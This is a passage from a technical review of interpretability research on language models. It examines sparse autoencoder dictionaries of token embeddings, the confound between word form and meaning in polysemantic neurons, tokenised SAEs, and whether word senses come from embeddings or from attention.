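Concepts can also be nested, as dogs are within mammals and mammals within animals. Park and colleagues studied such hierarchies in output embeddings. According to the summary in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), they represent a concept like "is an animal" as a vector of fixed length, and a category with several members as a polytope. The polytope is usually a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent in more dimensions), with one member at each corner. *Shape of Elephant* (Tikhonov, 2021) found that the whole cloud of static word vectors is shaped like a high-dimensional simplex with interpretable corners.

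A simplex is compatible with a sparse sum. Engels and colleagues give membership of a simplex as an example of a reducible feature, since only one corner applies at a time. However, a dictionary may leave out the parent concept. Suppose the rows for 20 animals, including "dog", are each the sum of a shared animal direction and a perpendicular species direction, both of length 1. A dictionary with separate atoms for "animal" and each species needs 21 atoms and uses two per token, with a total strength of 2. If each species atom instead includes the animal direction, the dictionary needs only 20 atoms and uses one per token, with a strength of 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the rows exactly, but the one without an animal atom is smaller and sparser.

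The result changes when the same parts appear in different combinations. If each of the twenty species has four tokens, such as "dog", "dogs", "puppy" and "puppies", a dictionary with one atom per token needs 80 atoms. A dictionary with separate atoms for each species, "animal", "plural" and "young" needs only 23, and uses two to four of them per token. Learning the shared parts therefore helps when fewer than 80 atoms are available for animals, though the dictionary could still merge "animal" into each species atom.

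A partial version of this problem is called absorption. An atom may respond to most animals but not to "dog", because the atom for "dog" already includes the animal direction. Dalili and Mahdavi measured how much other atoms stand in for the expected ones in ten families of words. The average was 46 per cent for the best ordinary SAE and 24 per cent for SASA.

Peng and colleagues predict that a large enough SAE recovers both parent and child concepts. They tested this on hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, again using vectors for whole texts. Recovery at every level was best with 65,536 or 131,072 atoms. Some parent concepts became harder to find as the SAE grew, then returned when it grew further. An SAE that large wouldn't work for GPT-2's embedding matrix, because it could give every token its own atom.

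The rows could still have nested structure, since *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes it to which words occur together. To detect this structure, we can look for parent directions in the averages of related rows or atoms, as well as in single atoms.

### Tokens as the features

If each token is a feature of its own, there are no shared concepts to find, and the overlaps between rows come from crowding. Liu and colleagues measured these overlaps by scaling every row of the output matrix to length 1 and taking the dot product of each pair. For n rows in m dimensions, the average squared overlap cannot be less than

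(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

For GPT-2 small, with 50,257 rows and 768 dimensions, this minimum is 0.00128, and random directions give 1/m, or 0.00130. Rows that spread out evenly are therefore close to the minimum, which explains the fall with dimension that Liu and colleagues found.

Rows made of shared concepts would give nearly the same result. Suppose each row is an equal-strength sum of thirty atoms, chosen at random from 12,288 random directions. Pairs of rows that share an atom would then raise the average squared overlap by only about 7 per cent. Liu and colleagues describe their measurements as quite noisy and did not fit a line to them, so a difference this small would not be visible in them.

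Individual pairs are more informative. Among 50,256 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to a given row typically has an overlap of about 0.15. Crowding alone would not produce an overlap of 0.5, and it would not explain why Deng and colleagues found "winter" near "season" in GPT-2. Liu and colleagues themselves expect the data to cause some overlap. For example, "cats" and "dogs" can both follow "I like", so training brings their output rows closer together.

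Comparing models of different sizes could show whether embeddings overlap because of crowding or shared meaning. Increasing the number of dimensions from 768 to 3,072 halves the typical overlap due to crowding, from 0.036 to 0.018. The overlap between "cat" and "dog" should shrink much less if it comes from shared meaning. If a large overlap persists, that would rule out the purest form of the token account, but the overlap could still come from clusters of similar tokens instead of reusable concepts.

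If tokens were independent features, a dictionary of 12,288 atoms could copy at most 12,288 rows of the embedding matrix. It would fit the other rows, including any held out from training, no better than it would fit noise.

### Spelling and frequency

The rows may also contain information about a token that has nothing to do with its senses. A language model receives "season" as a single number rather than as letters, but it can learn from text that the word starts with S. Researchers often use first letters to test SAEs because the right answer is known. In Dalili and Mahdavi's tests on GPT-2, the atoms for a letter sometimes all failed to indicate it, and another atom carried it instead. This happened 21 per cent of the time in the best ordinary SAE and 9 per cent of the time in SASA. These tests used a hidden layer, so they don't show whether the letter is in the embedding row or an early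 layer computes it from the token's identity.

If the rows encode first letters, a sparse dictionary should find them easily. Twenty-six atoms, each shared by about 1,900 tokens on average, would reduce the error below that of a random matrix with the same covariance, and they would also work on rows held out of training. A dictionary of spellings could therefore pass the same controls for memorisation as a dictionary of meanings, so someone has to examine the atoms to determine which it is.

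Frequency poses a different problem, because every token has a frequency. GPT-2's embedding rows have to encode it, because the model also uses them to score the next token. Even with no useful context, "the" has to score far higher than a rare surname. If one token makes up 5 per cent of text and another appears once in every ten million tokens, their scores must differ by about 13, the natural logarithm of 500,000. Training can achieve this by giving the model's final vector a component that is nearly constant across contexts, and giving common tokens more of that component in their rows.

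A sparse dictionary is poorly suited to a graded property like frequency. An atom for frequency would be active on a large share of the tokens and take up one of the few nonzero coefficients in each of their codes. Without that atom, other atoms would partly encode frequency, and a food atom might respond more strongly to "bread" than to "quinoa" only because "bread" is more common. We could fit the frequency direction first and subtract each row's component along it, but this would also remove any meaning that varies along that direction.

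### Is there a smooth surface underneath?

The rows might instead lie on a smooth surface of fairly low dimension, called a manifold, with similar tokens close together. A dictionary would have to cover such a surface with atoms, as it does the circle. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests this idea on the input embeddings of four models by counting the tokens within a distance r of a given token. On a flat sheet, doubling r multiplies the count by four. On a smooth surface of dimension d, the count grows in proportion to r^d, so plotting log count against log r gives a straight line with slope d.

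A significant change of slope at a token is evidence against a manifold there. A second test allows for different dimensions at two scales. For example, in a long, narrow strip, the slope is 2 at short distances and 1 at distances beyond its width. In such a shape, the slope can only decrease as distance grows, so the second test rejects even this looser hypothesis if the slope increases.

Robinson and colleagues rejected the manifold hypothesis at these numbers of tokens, using a significance level of 0.001. The last column is the number that would fall below that level by chance if the p-values had no correction for multiple testing:

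| Model | Tokens | Rejections | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 |

The paper describes its smallest p-values as accounting for multiple testing, but unless the correction covers the whole vocabulary, most of the listed tokens could be false positives. The strongest cases are less likely to be. GPT-2's smallest p-value is about 3 in 100 million, and one that small would occur by chance in a vocabulary this size only about 0.14 per cent of the time.

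The dimension estimates are broader evidence against a single smooth surface. At short distances, a quarter of GPT-2's tokens have an estimated dimension of 20 or less, and another quarter have 531 or more. The median is 389 at short distances and 14 at longer ones. With a dimension of 389, increasing the radius by less than 0.2 per cent doubles the number of neighbours. Noise would produce the same effect, so the median of 14 may reflect meaning better.

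Robinson and colleagues suggest that some of the irregularities come from words with several meanings, such as "affect" and "wins", which can each be a noun or a verb. But many ordinary English words have several meanings, and the same list also contains "Malaysian" and "laughable". They also note that the irregular tokens in GPT-2 can only begin a word, but they label only 45 of the 68 this way, and that count means little without the share of such tokens in the whole vocabulary. To support either explanation, they would need to compare the irregular tokens with others of similar frequency.

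Failing the manifold test is consistent with a sparse dictionary, because sparse sums don't generally form a manifold. If each row uses two atoms from a large set, the rows lie on many intersecting planes, and the space isn't smooth where they intersect. If some tokens use two atoms and others ten, the local dimension also varies. Clusters of different shapes and leftover training noise could also produce these results, and the test can't distinguish between these kinds of irregularity.

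## How much of what a dictionary finds is the word form and not the meaning?

An atom that responds to "bank" in sentences about loans and in sentences about rivers may represent only the word form. A researcher who sees a neuron do this may instead conclude that the model has compressed two unrelated concepts into it. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) tried to measure how often the shared word is the better explanation. They mostly studied neurons in the MLP, the part of each transformer layer that processes every position separately, then extended the question to SAEs.

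### Same word or same meaning

Their design compares pairs of sentences that share a word, a meaning, both or neither:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (loans), "bank" (loans) | "bank" (loans), "bank" (river) |
| Different word | "bank" (loans), "lender" | "bank" (loans), "kick" |

For each pair, they took the activations of a layer's MLP neurons at the target word and calculated their cosine similarity. Let B be the average similarity when a pair shares both word and meaning, W when it shares only the word, M when it shares only the meaning, and N when it shares neither. The lexical contribution ratio is

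R_lex = (W − M) / (B − N)

Suppose sharing a word adds w to the similarity, sharing a meaning adds m, and the two effects add up. Then R_lex equals (w − m)/(w + m). It is 0 if word and meaning matter equally and 1 if only the word matters. The word's share of the combined effect is (1 + R_lex)/2, so even an R_lex of 0.29 means the word contributes about 65 per cent.

The sentences come from SemCor, a collection of 1960s texts in which people marked the WordNet sense of each word. Ait Hou and Hwa chose 407 nouns and verbs, each with two quite different senses and about ten sentences per sense. SemCor also contained a usable synonym for 251 of them. They tested nine models with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters, including GPT-2, BERT and LLaMA-2.

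A shared word produced more overlap than a shared meaning in every model. In GPT-2, R_lex fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share fell from 87 to 65 per cent. In LLaMA-2 70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for pairs with the same word and 0.076 for pairs with the same meaning. Pairs with the same word also overlapped more when the researchers compared which neurons were active, and when they used the outputs of attention heads.

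The exact values depend heavily on the choice of words. With 20 nouns in sentences from Wikipedia, GPT-2's ratio ran from 0.98 to 0.57. The comparison also somewhat favours word form over meaning, because two occurrences of "bank" are exactly the same word, while "bank" and "lender" have only roughly the same meaning.

### What the embedding already explains

Two identically spelled words normally have the same embedding row, whatever they mean. In the embedding matrix, W and B are therefore both 1, apart from complications such as plurals, and the ratio becomes

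R_lex = (1 − M) / (1 − N)

This is high by construction. It would be exactly 1 if synonyms' rows were no more similar than those of unrelated words. GPT-2's value is 0.713, so the average similarity of synonyms' rows is 29 per cent of the way from that of unrelated words to that of identical rows. The two effects are not additive here, since sharing a meaning cannot make two identical rows more similar.

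Ait Hou and Hwa calculated this baseline for eight of their models and set a criterion. If R_lex in the MLP layers exceeds the baseline, the effect of the word form is not simply inherited from the embedding. They conclude that the models meet the criterion, but their own figures support this only for the first layer, which they number 0:

| Model | Embedding | Layer 0 | Next layer listed |
|---|---|---|---|
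| GPT-2 | 0.713 | 0.735 | 0.629 (layer 1) |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.720 | 0.751 | 0.700 (layer 1) |
| BERT | 0.778 | 0.662 | 0.566 (layer 1) |
| ELECTRA | 0.727 | 0.686 | 0.528 (layer 1) |
| Pythia-12B | 0.891 | 0.913 | 0.516 (layer 5) |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.815 | 0.911 | 0.406 (layer 5) |

BERT and ELECTRA, which can use the words on both sides of the target, fall below the baseline immediately. The other four models exceed it in layer 0 but are below it at every later layer listed. Two smaller Pythia models also exceed it slightly in layer 0.

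Even the rise in layer 0 is weak evidence, because an untrained layer can produce one. If synonyms' rows have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and unrelated rows 0.3, the ratio is 0.71. Passing the rows through a very wide layer of random weights followed by a ReLU raises the similarities to about 0.61 and 0.48, and the ratio to 0.76. GPT-2's increase of 0.02 is smaller than that, but LLaMA-2-13B's increase of nearly 0.10 is larger and may need another explanation.

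The simplest reading of the results is that the word form's influence starts in the embedding and weakens as the layers add information from context. The token's embedding row stays in the residual stream, so later neurons can still respond to it, and the word form is no less of a problem for someone interpreting those neurons. But the evidence doesn't show that later layers strengthen the word form's influence.

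### Word form or a sum of meanings?

The experiment also does not justify a label as narrow as "word form". The comparison detects anything that two occurrences of a word share and two synonyms do not, including the word's other meanings.

Suppose every row is the sum of five perpendicular concept atoms of equal strength, as in a simplified version of Arora and colleagues' dictionary, and no atom represents spelling or the identity of a word. Two occurrences of "bank" share all five atoms, so their similarity is 1. If "bank" and "lender" share one atom, their similarity is 0.2, and if unrelated words share none, their similarity is 0. R_lex is then 0.8. If "bank" and "lender" share two atoms instead, R_lex is 0.6. GPT-2's 0.713 lies between these values, so a matrix made entirely of shared concepts could produce it.

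For the same reason, an atom that is active whatever a word means in context need not represent the word's form. If the row for "bank" contains a finance atom and a river atom, both are active every time the word appears. The finance atom would then be active even in a sentence about a river, but it would still represent meaning, since "loan" and "credit" share it. The superposition hypothesis predicts this for a fixed vector.

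Ait Hou and Hwa looked for such atoms in public SAEs for GPT-2. They counted an atom as active for a word if it responded in more than 30 per cent of the sentences for either sense. An active atom was sense-blind if it responded to both senses and its average strengths for the two differed by less than half a standard deviation. The percentages below are averages over words:

| Layer | Active atoms per word, 32k SAE | Sense-blind, 32k SAE | Sense-blind, 128k SAE |
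|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.6 | 31.7% | 32.6% |
| 2 | 27.8 | 29.1% | 31.3% |
| 5 | 21.3 | 24.1% | 25.7% |
| 8 | 18.6 | 17.7% | 22.4% |
| 11 | 18.4 | 28.9% | 25.9% |

The range was 19 to 36 per cent for Pythia-410M and 18 to 36 per cent in the paper overall. These are shares of the atoms active for an ambiguous word, not of all the atoms in a dictionary. They may be too low because, with ten sentences per sense, an atom whose strength is unrelated to sense would still differ between senses by more than half a standard deviation about a quarter of the time by chance.

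A dictionary four times as large did not reduce the proportion, which counts against the idea that SAEs blend senses only because they have too few atoms. We can't tell from this how many of the sense-blind atoms represent a word and how many represent a concept that the word's row always contains. We could separate the two by checking whether an atom for "bank" also responds to "lender" and "credit".

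### The atom that responded to 232 words

Ait Hou and Hwa's main example is feature 5132, an atom in the 32k SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2. It is sense-blind for 232 of their 407 words, including "foot", "church", "dance" and "cell". They conclude that it encodes lexical form.

That conclusion is hard to accept, because an atom for a word form should distinguish that word from others. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes information about SAE features, lists feature 5132 as active on 47.488 per cent of tokens. Whether such an atom is on or off gives at most one bit, and identifying one of 407 words takes about 8.7 bits. The strength of its activation could provide the rest only if it varied systematically from word to word.

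The figure of 232 is also close to what chance would produce. With ten sentences per sense, an atom that switched on at random for 47.5 per cent of tokens would count as sense-blind for roughly 220 to 300 of the 407 words, depending on how often it must respond to each sense to qualify.

Neuronpedia's automatic label, "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", is no more convincing, because the atom responds to nearly half of all tokens. The tokens whose scores it raises most include ")?", "actionDate" and "Merit". They don't suggest a better label, and the effects are small.

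Other SAEs contain many atoms like this. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied atoms that are active on more than a tenth of tokens, mainly in Google's Gemma 2 2B. Some depended on a token's position in a sentence or paragraph. Others distinguished nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from other words. An atom of this second kind would respond to most of Ait Hou and Hwa's words in either sense, since all 407 are nouns or verbs.

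Sun and colleagues mostly found these part-of-speech atoms in early layers. In the middle layers, some atoms stayed active over long stretches of text about one topic, and the topic changed between texts. Most atoms that were active on over 30 per cent of tokens also had a partner pointing in nearly the opposite direction, so the pair described a single axis. The same pattern appeared in GPT-2. Feature 5132 could belong to such a pair, which would be easy to check by looking for its partner. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the frequently active atoms, so feature 5132 may well have no simple description yet.

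### Removing the neurons

Neurons that distinguish senses might matter to the model differently from those that do not. For each word, Ait Hou and Hwa took the difference between a neuron's average activations for the two senses and divided it by the standard deviation of the neuron's activations. They called the neuron sense-selective if the result was above 2, and sense-blind if it was below 0.5 and the neuron was reasonably active. In every layer of GPT-2, fewer than 1 per cent of neurons were sense-selective.

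They then replaced the activations of 142 neurons at a time with their averages, at the position of the target word, and measured the change in perplexity. Perplexity rises when the model predicts text less well. These are the results for 53 words in GPT-2:

| Neurons replaced | Change on sentences with sense A | Change on sentences with sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
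| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The gap between the two columns is on average 6.6 times as large for sense-selective neurons as for sense-blind ones. Most of this difference comes from sense B. Replacing random neurons changed perplexity on sense A by 0.64, more than replacing the neurons selective for that sense did, so the sense A result could be noise. A separate test measured whether GPT-2 predicted words suited to the right sense. Replacing sense-selective neurons reduced accuracy by 8 percentage points from 73 per cent, while replacing sense-blind ones reduced it by less than 1 point.

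Ignoring the less selective neurons also helped a little in practice. Ait Hou and Hwa trained classifiers to identify the sense of 20 ambiguous nouns from GPT-2's neurons. Accuracy was 89.8 per cent with the most selective quarter of the neurons, 88.3 per cent with all neurons and 83.6 per cent with sense-blind ones. The last figure looks high for neurons that supposedly carry no information about sense, and classifiers using sense-blind neurons were right only 41.9 per cent of the time in an earlier test. Some of the difference may come from the data, because a classifier can score well by always choosing a word's dominant sense.

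The knowledge-editing experiment was meant to change a model's prediction for one sense of a word without changing its prediction for the other. It used ROME, a method that changes a model's association with a subject by altering one weight matrix. An ordinary edit scored 0.519 for selectivity, an edit restricted to sense-selective neurons scored 0.540, and one restricted to sense-blind neurons scored 0.512. The improvement from 0.519 to 0.540 is statistically significant (p = 0.002) but small.

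Ait Hou and Hwa also argue that the word form occupies a small, removable part of the activation space. For 62 words, they subtracted the average activation for a synonym from the average for the word itself, then found the main directions among these differences. Removing the top 20 directions reduced R_lex from 0.65 to 0.41 in GPT-2 and from 0.59 to 0.29 in Pythia-1B. When they removed 50 directions, synonyms became more similar to each other than two senses of the same word were.

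This result is partly built into the method. The 62 differences span at most 62 dimensions, so removing 50 directions removes most of what separates these words from their synonyms, whatever the cause. Testing the directions on words that weren't used to define them would be more informative. The signs of the reported similarity changes are also probably reversed. As reported, same-word pairs became more similar and synonyms less similar, which would widen the gap and contradict the reported result.

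How much the confound distorts existing counts of polysemantic neurons depends on the measure. Among pairs of inputs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron, about 57 per cent shared a word form. The researchers warn that this is not a general rate, because they built the dataset around repeated ambiguous words. When they corrected the standard score for word form, 6.5 per cent of the neurons flagged as polysemantic in layer 6 were no longer flagged, and the average across layers was 10.4 per cent. They consider this a conservative estimate because the correction covers only the 50 strongest detectors of each word.

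### Giving every token its own vector

We can also change the SAE so that it needs fewer word-form atoms, rather than look for these atoms in a finished SAE. *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) does this by adding a learned vector for each token in the vocabulary.

They note that ordinary text gives an SAE many examples of common tokens, and that an activation usually resembles the one the same token produces with no context. They compared activations from longer texts with activations for each token alone. In more than 20 per cent of cases, the closest single-token activation was that of the text's last token or a near-identical one, such as its capitalised form. This held at every layer they examined, even for Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. An SAE can therefore reduce its error a lot by learning atoms for the most common tokens. In keeping with this, a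 public SAE for GPT-2 small, from the RES-JB set, reconstructed common tokens more accurately than rare ones and used fewer atoms for them.

Dooms and Wilhelm leave the SAE's encoder as it was and add one term to the decoder:

x̂ = W_d a + b + T(t)

Here a holds the strengths of the atoms, t is the current token, and T(t) is its row in a lookup table. Suppose the activation for "bank" after "river" is the sum of a standard "bank" vector and a river direction. An ordinary SAE needs atoms for both. In the tokenised version, the table supplies the "bank" vector, so the atoms only have to add the river direction.

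Training adjusts the table together with the rest of the SAE. Dooms and Wilhelm started each row at half the activation its token produces without context. They estimate that the trained table supplies about 0.6 of that activation in GPT-2's middle layers and about 0.5 in later ones.

### What the table improves

On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, tokenised SAEs needed about 25 per cent fewer atoms per activation than ordinary SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error. At that rate, thirty atoms and a table row would replace forty atoms. Tokenised SAEs also improved reconstruction in every layer from 5 to 11 and reached the ordinary SAEs' final quality six to ten times faster.

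Part of the improvement may come from size. Each SAE has 12,288 atoms, with about 18.9 million parameters in its encoder and decoder. The table adds 38.6 million, as many as GPT-2's whole embedding matrix. It works like a second dictionary with one atom for each of the 50,257 tokens, but the count of atoms per activation doesn't include the table's atoms. An ordinary SAE with 62,545 atoms would be a fairer comparison. Training is probably quick partly because the table's starting values already describe each token well.

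The table also helped in Pythia-1.4B, a larger model. To measure reconstruction, Dooms and Wilhelm replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and calculated how much this increased the loss on the next token, as a fraction of the original loss:

| Layer | TopK SAE | Tokenised TopK SAE | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.076 | 0.045 | 41% |
| 16 | 0.081 | 0.055 | 32% |
| 20 | 0.155 | 0.121 | 22% |

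The benefit shrinks in later layers, as we would expect if context gradually changes what the token alone contributes. These SAEs were trained on only 70 million tokens, and Dooms and Wilhelm call them undertrained. Short training may favour the tokenised version because it has a head start, although they saw no sign of the ordinary SAEs catching up.

### How many atoms stand for a token?

Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35 to 45 per cent of the atoms in the RES-JB SAEs mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70 per cent reconstruct common two-token sequences. To see which atoms depend on single tokens, they gave the model each token by itself. In layer 8, 76 per cent of the atoms responded to at least one token, while fewer than 5 per cent of those in the tokenised SAEs responded strongly to any.

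Dooms and Wilhelm also described the first 21 atoms of a layer 8 SAE by hand. Nine of these (43 per cent) respond to one token, such as "told", "example" or "Pier". Others respond to a group, such as "weeks", "months" and "years", or "solved", "addressed" and "resolved". They consider more than half of the list uninteresting because those atoms only reconstruct tokens. But if embeddings share concepts, a dictionary should find groups like these.

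The kind of atom that appears depends on the size of the dictionary. When Dooms and Wilhelm compared SAEs of different sizes, the smallest had too few atoms to represent individual tokens or small groups of them. Medium-sized ones had atoms that each responded to several tokens, and in the largest ones more atoms responded to specific tokens. A dictionary learned from the embedding matrix can memorise rows in the same way, and a concept like lengths of time may then have no atom of its own, only separate atoms for "week", "month" and "year".

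A stricter definition gives a far lower count for the same set of SAEs. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked at the 20 strongest activations of each atom. For an atom to qualify, at least 60 per cent of these had to come from one whole word or its variants, and the highest had to exceed the next by at least 30 per cent of its own value. Only 364 atoms qualified, 91 per cent of them in layer 0. That is 0.12 per cent of all 294,912 atoms. The paper reports 1.48 per cent because it divides the total for all twelve layers by the number of atoms in a single layer.

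The required gap between the two highest activations may explain some of the difference. The formula would exclude an atom that responded equally strongly to every occurrence of "season" and to nothing else. When Cho and colleagues lowered the thresholds and allowed word fragments, the count rose to 7,171, or 2.4 per cent of all the atoms. Dooms and Wilhelm's test is also broader, because an atom passes if a token without context is enough to activate it, even if it responds to many different tokens.

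The atoms that met the strict definition do seem to represent tokens. Their average cosine similarity with the embedding row of their token was 0.67, compared with 0.39 for other atoms. In a wider experiment on several models, Cho and colleagues deleted atoms selected for their similarity to embedding rows. This significantly lowered the model's score for the matching token in 178 of 208 combinations of layer and SAE. The model's predictions can therefore depend on atoms for tokens, even if these atoms may not interest someone looking for concepts.

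Atoms that researchers select for an abstract property can also activate mostly on a few tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examines the atoms that rank highest as indicators of reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 30 and 78 per cent of them had over half their total activation on 30 tokens. Those tokens could share a meaning, so this result doesn't show that the atoms respond to word form. To find out, we would have to test whether such an atom responds to a new word with the same meaning.

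### What is left for the atoms

If the table represents the tokens, the remaining atoms should be free to represent more complex properties. To check this, Dooms and Wilhelm scored the complexity of a sample of 20 features by hand, from 1 (a single token) to 5 (a deep semantic property), without knowing which SAE they came from. With the table, the average score rose from 1.1 to 2.9 for a standard SAE and from 1.7 to 3.0 for a TopK SAE.

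But the RES-JB SAE, which has no table, scored 2.5, so two ordinary SAEs differed by about as much as an ordinary one and its tokenised version. Dooms and Wilhelm call the results preliminary because they tested so few features. A measurement on many more atoms supported the same conclusion. For each atom, they took the text that activated it most and found how many of the text's final tokens were enough to activate it. More atoms needed at least three tokens in the tokenised SAEs than in the ordinary ones.

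*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) argues that SAEs are biased toward surface features because they are trained to reconstruct the activation at one token position at a time. Temporal SAEs, a variant that encourages neighbouring positions to use similar atoms, still have to reconstruct each position separately. By this argument, a lookup table makes token information easier to represent but does not change the training task.

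A lookup table would not help us decompose the embedding matrix. Each row depends only on its token, so the table could copy the whole matrix and leave nothing for the atoms to reconstruct. If the row for "season" is a sum of concepts such as yearly seasons and lengths of time, the table would store that sum without separating it into those concepts. We would still have to learn a dictionary from the rows of the table to find out whether tokens share concepts.

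## Does a token's meaning come from its embedding or from attention?

According to the selection account, a token's embedding is a sum of all its senses, and a later part of the model uses context to select among them. In "we sat on the river bank", the embedding of "bank" would include a financial sense that the sentence doesn't need. According to the rival addition account, the embedding is little more than a label that distinguishes "bank" from other tokens, and attention adds the meaning from the surrounding words.

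Every "bank" has the same vector before the first attention layer, apart from the position vector that GPT-2 adds. Any feature that is active for only one sense must therefore depend on context. An SAE atom in layer 8 that responds to river banks but not to savings banks doesn't favour either the embedding account or the attention account, because we would expect such atoms under both.

The selection and addition accounts disagree about where the model stores the fact that a bank can be the edge of a river. Attention can bring in "river" from an earlier position, but that alone doesn't supply the sense "edge of a river". On the selection account, the embedding row for "bank" already contains the riverside sense, and "river" only strengthens it. On the addition account, the sense is in the weights of later layers, which combine the label for "bank" with the information about rivers.

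Finding both senses early in the network wouldn't show whether they came from the token's embedding. In Pythia models, the attention and MLP parts of a layer work from the same input, so the first MLP receives only the token's own embedding row, as Solinsky and Pakhomov point out in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*. Even if that row only identified the token, the MLP could use it to look up a list of senses before any context arrived. To find out what the row contributes, we have to change it.

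### The sum at "bank"

To set its weights at "bank", an attention head multiplies the vector there by one matrix to get a query, and the vector at each position it can draw on by another to get a key. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights α that sum to 1. The head's linear projection is the product of two further matrices, written W_OV. In the first layer, if we ignore position and normalisation, the new vector is

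x_bank = e_bank + Σⱼ αⱼ W_OV eⱼ

where eⱼ is the row for the token at position j. Each head in the layer adds a sum of this kind. W_OV is the same for every sentence, so context affects the result only through the neighbouring rows and the weights they receive.

Suppose e_bank = 0.6 money + 0.4 river, where money and river are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the row for "river" is simply the river direction. A head gives "river" a weight of 0.5 and copies its river component unchanged. If we ignore the other tokens,

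x_bank = 0.6 money + 0.4 river + 0.5 river = 0.6 money + 0.9 river

The vector's cosine similarity with the river direction rises from 0.55 to 0.83, and its similarity with money falls from 0.83 to 0.55. River is now the stronger sense, but the money component is still 0.6. Most models rescale the vector before each layer uses it, which shrinks the money component as the rest grows but never removes it. If only river is added, the river component would have to reach about 6 to bring the similarity with money down to 0.1.

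An attention head can remove the financial sense of "bank" by adding the negative of its money component. Suppose "bank" is 0.4 river + 0.6 money and attends to "river" with a weight of 0.5. If W_OV turns river into river − 1.2 money, the head adds 0.5 river − 0.6 money, which leaves 0.9 river and no money. The money component cancels exactly only at that weight. At 0.25, half of it remains, and at 0.75 it becomes −0.3. The head would also add −0.6 money to "boat" if "boat" gave "river" a weight of 0.5, so its queries have to restrict this attention to words like "bank".

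A nonlinear layer can make the removal depend on what attention has added. Suppose an MLP neuron computes ReLU(river − money), where river and money are the strengths of the two components at "bank". It outputs 0 for the bare row and 0.3 after attention has added river. If the neuron writes −2 money per unit of output, it removes the whole 0.6 of money, but only when the clue is present.

The model doesn't have to remove the unwanted sense. A neuron that computes ReLU(money − river) outputs 0.2 for the bare row and 0 after attention adds the clue. Layers that rely on this neuron receive no signal for the financial sense, although it is still in the residual stream. Finding the money direction in a late layer therefore doesn't show that the model has misread the sentence.

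On the addition account, e_bank is only a label direction of length 1, and the same head produces label + 0.5 river. A neuron that computes ReLU(label + river − 1.2) outputs 0.3 for this vector and 0 for "bank" without a clue. The neuron can then write a riverside direction that was in neither embedding row. The MLP therefore adds the meaning, using the clue that attention brought in. A real model could mix the two accounts, storing a word's common meaning in its embedding row and a rare one in later weights.

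### Three interventions

To tell the accounts apart, we can change one part of the sum and measure what the model predicts next:

| Change to "river bank" | If context selects a sense | If attention adds the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the river component from the row for "bank" | The riverside sense weakens or disappears | Little changes |
| Cut attention from "bank" to "river" | "bank" goes back to a mixture, mostly financial | "bank" has a label but no particular sense |
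| Replace the row for "bank" with a meaningless vector | The topic of rivers remains, but the senses of "bank" are lost | The same if later layers need the label; otherwise little changes |

The first change separates the accounts best. In the example above, removing river from the row leaves 0.6 money + 0.5 river after attention. The neuron that should cancel the financial sense then outputs 0, so the wrong sense remains stronger even though the clue is present. On the addition account, the row has no river component to remove. A fair test would also remove an unrelated component of the same size, because any damage to the row might affect the prediction.

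Cutting attention is less informative. Without context, later layers could still use the label to look up the most common sense of "bank", so a financial reading would fit both accounts. Replacing the row with a random vector may make later layers fail for reasons unrelated to meaning, because they never received such a vector in training.

Solinsky and Pakhomov made the first change, but for grammatical number rather than word senses. Ait Hou and Hwa experimented on word senses in GPT-2, but they replaced the activations of MLP neurons and left the token's embedding row unchanged. Heap and colleagues ran a control similar to the third change, in which each token got a new random vector every time it occurred. But this randomized the embeddings of the clue words as well as those of the ambiguous words, and the study was about SAE atoms, not which meaning the model assigns to a word.

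### Changing a noun's number

Solinsky and Pakhomov studied how Pythia-70m, which has six layers and 512 dimensions, chooses between verbs like "is" and "are" after a prompt such as "The man in the park". They trained SAEs on its token embeddings and on the outputs of its attention and MLP layers. They then trained SAEs on the token embeddings of two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The prompts came in pairs that differed only in whether one noun was singular or plural. To test an embedding atom, the researchers took the prompt with "men", set the atom's strength at that noun to its value for "man", and measured how far the model's preference between singular and plural verbs moved. They calculated this preference from the probabilities of the singular and plural forms of 367 verbs, giving more weight to likely verbs. An effect of 1 means the preference moved all the way to its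 value on the singular prompt. They also made the opposite change, from singular to plural.

The table gives the results for the most effective plural atom in each model. The first number in each pair is for making a plural noun singular, and the second is for making a singular noun plural:

| Model | "man" in "The man in the park" | "man" in "The man that the dog sees" | "dog" in "The man that the dog" |
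|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.63, 0.26 | 0.64, 0.21 | 0.74, 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.47, 0.25 | 0.56, 0.26 | 1.10, 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.46, 0.69 | 0.88, 0.96 |

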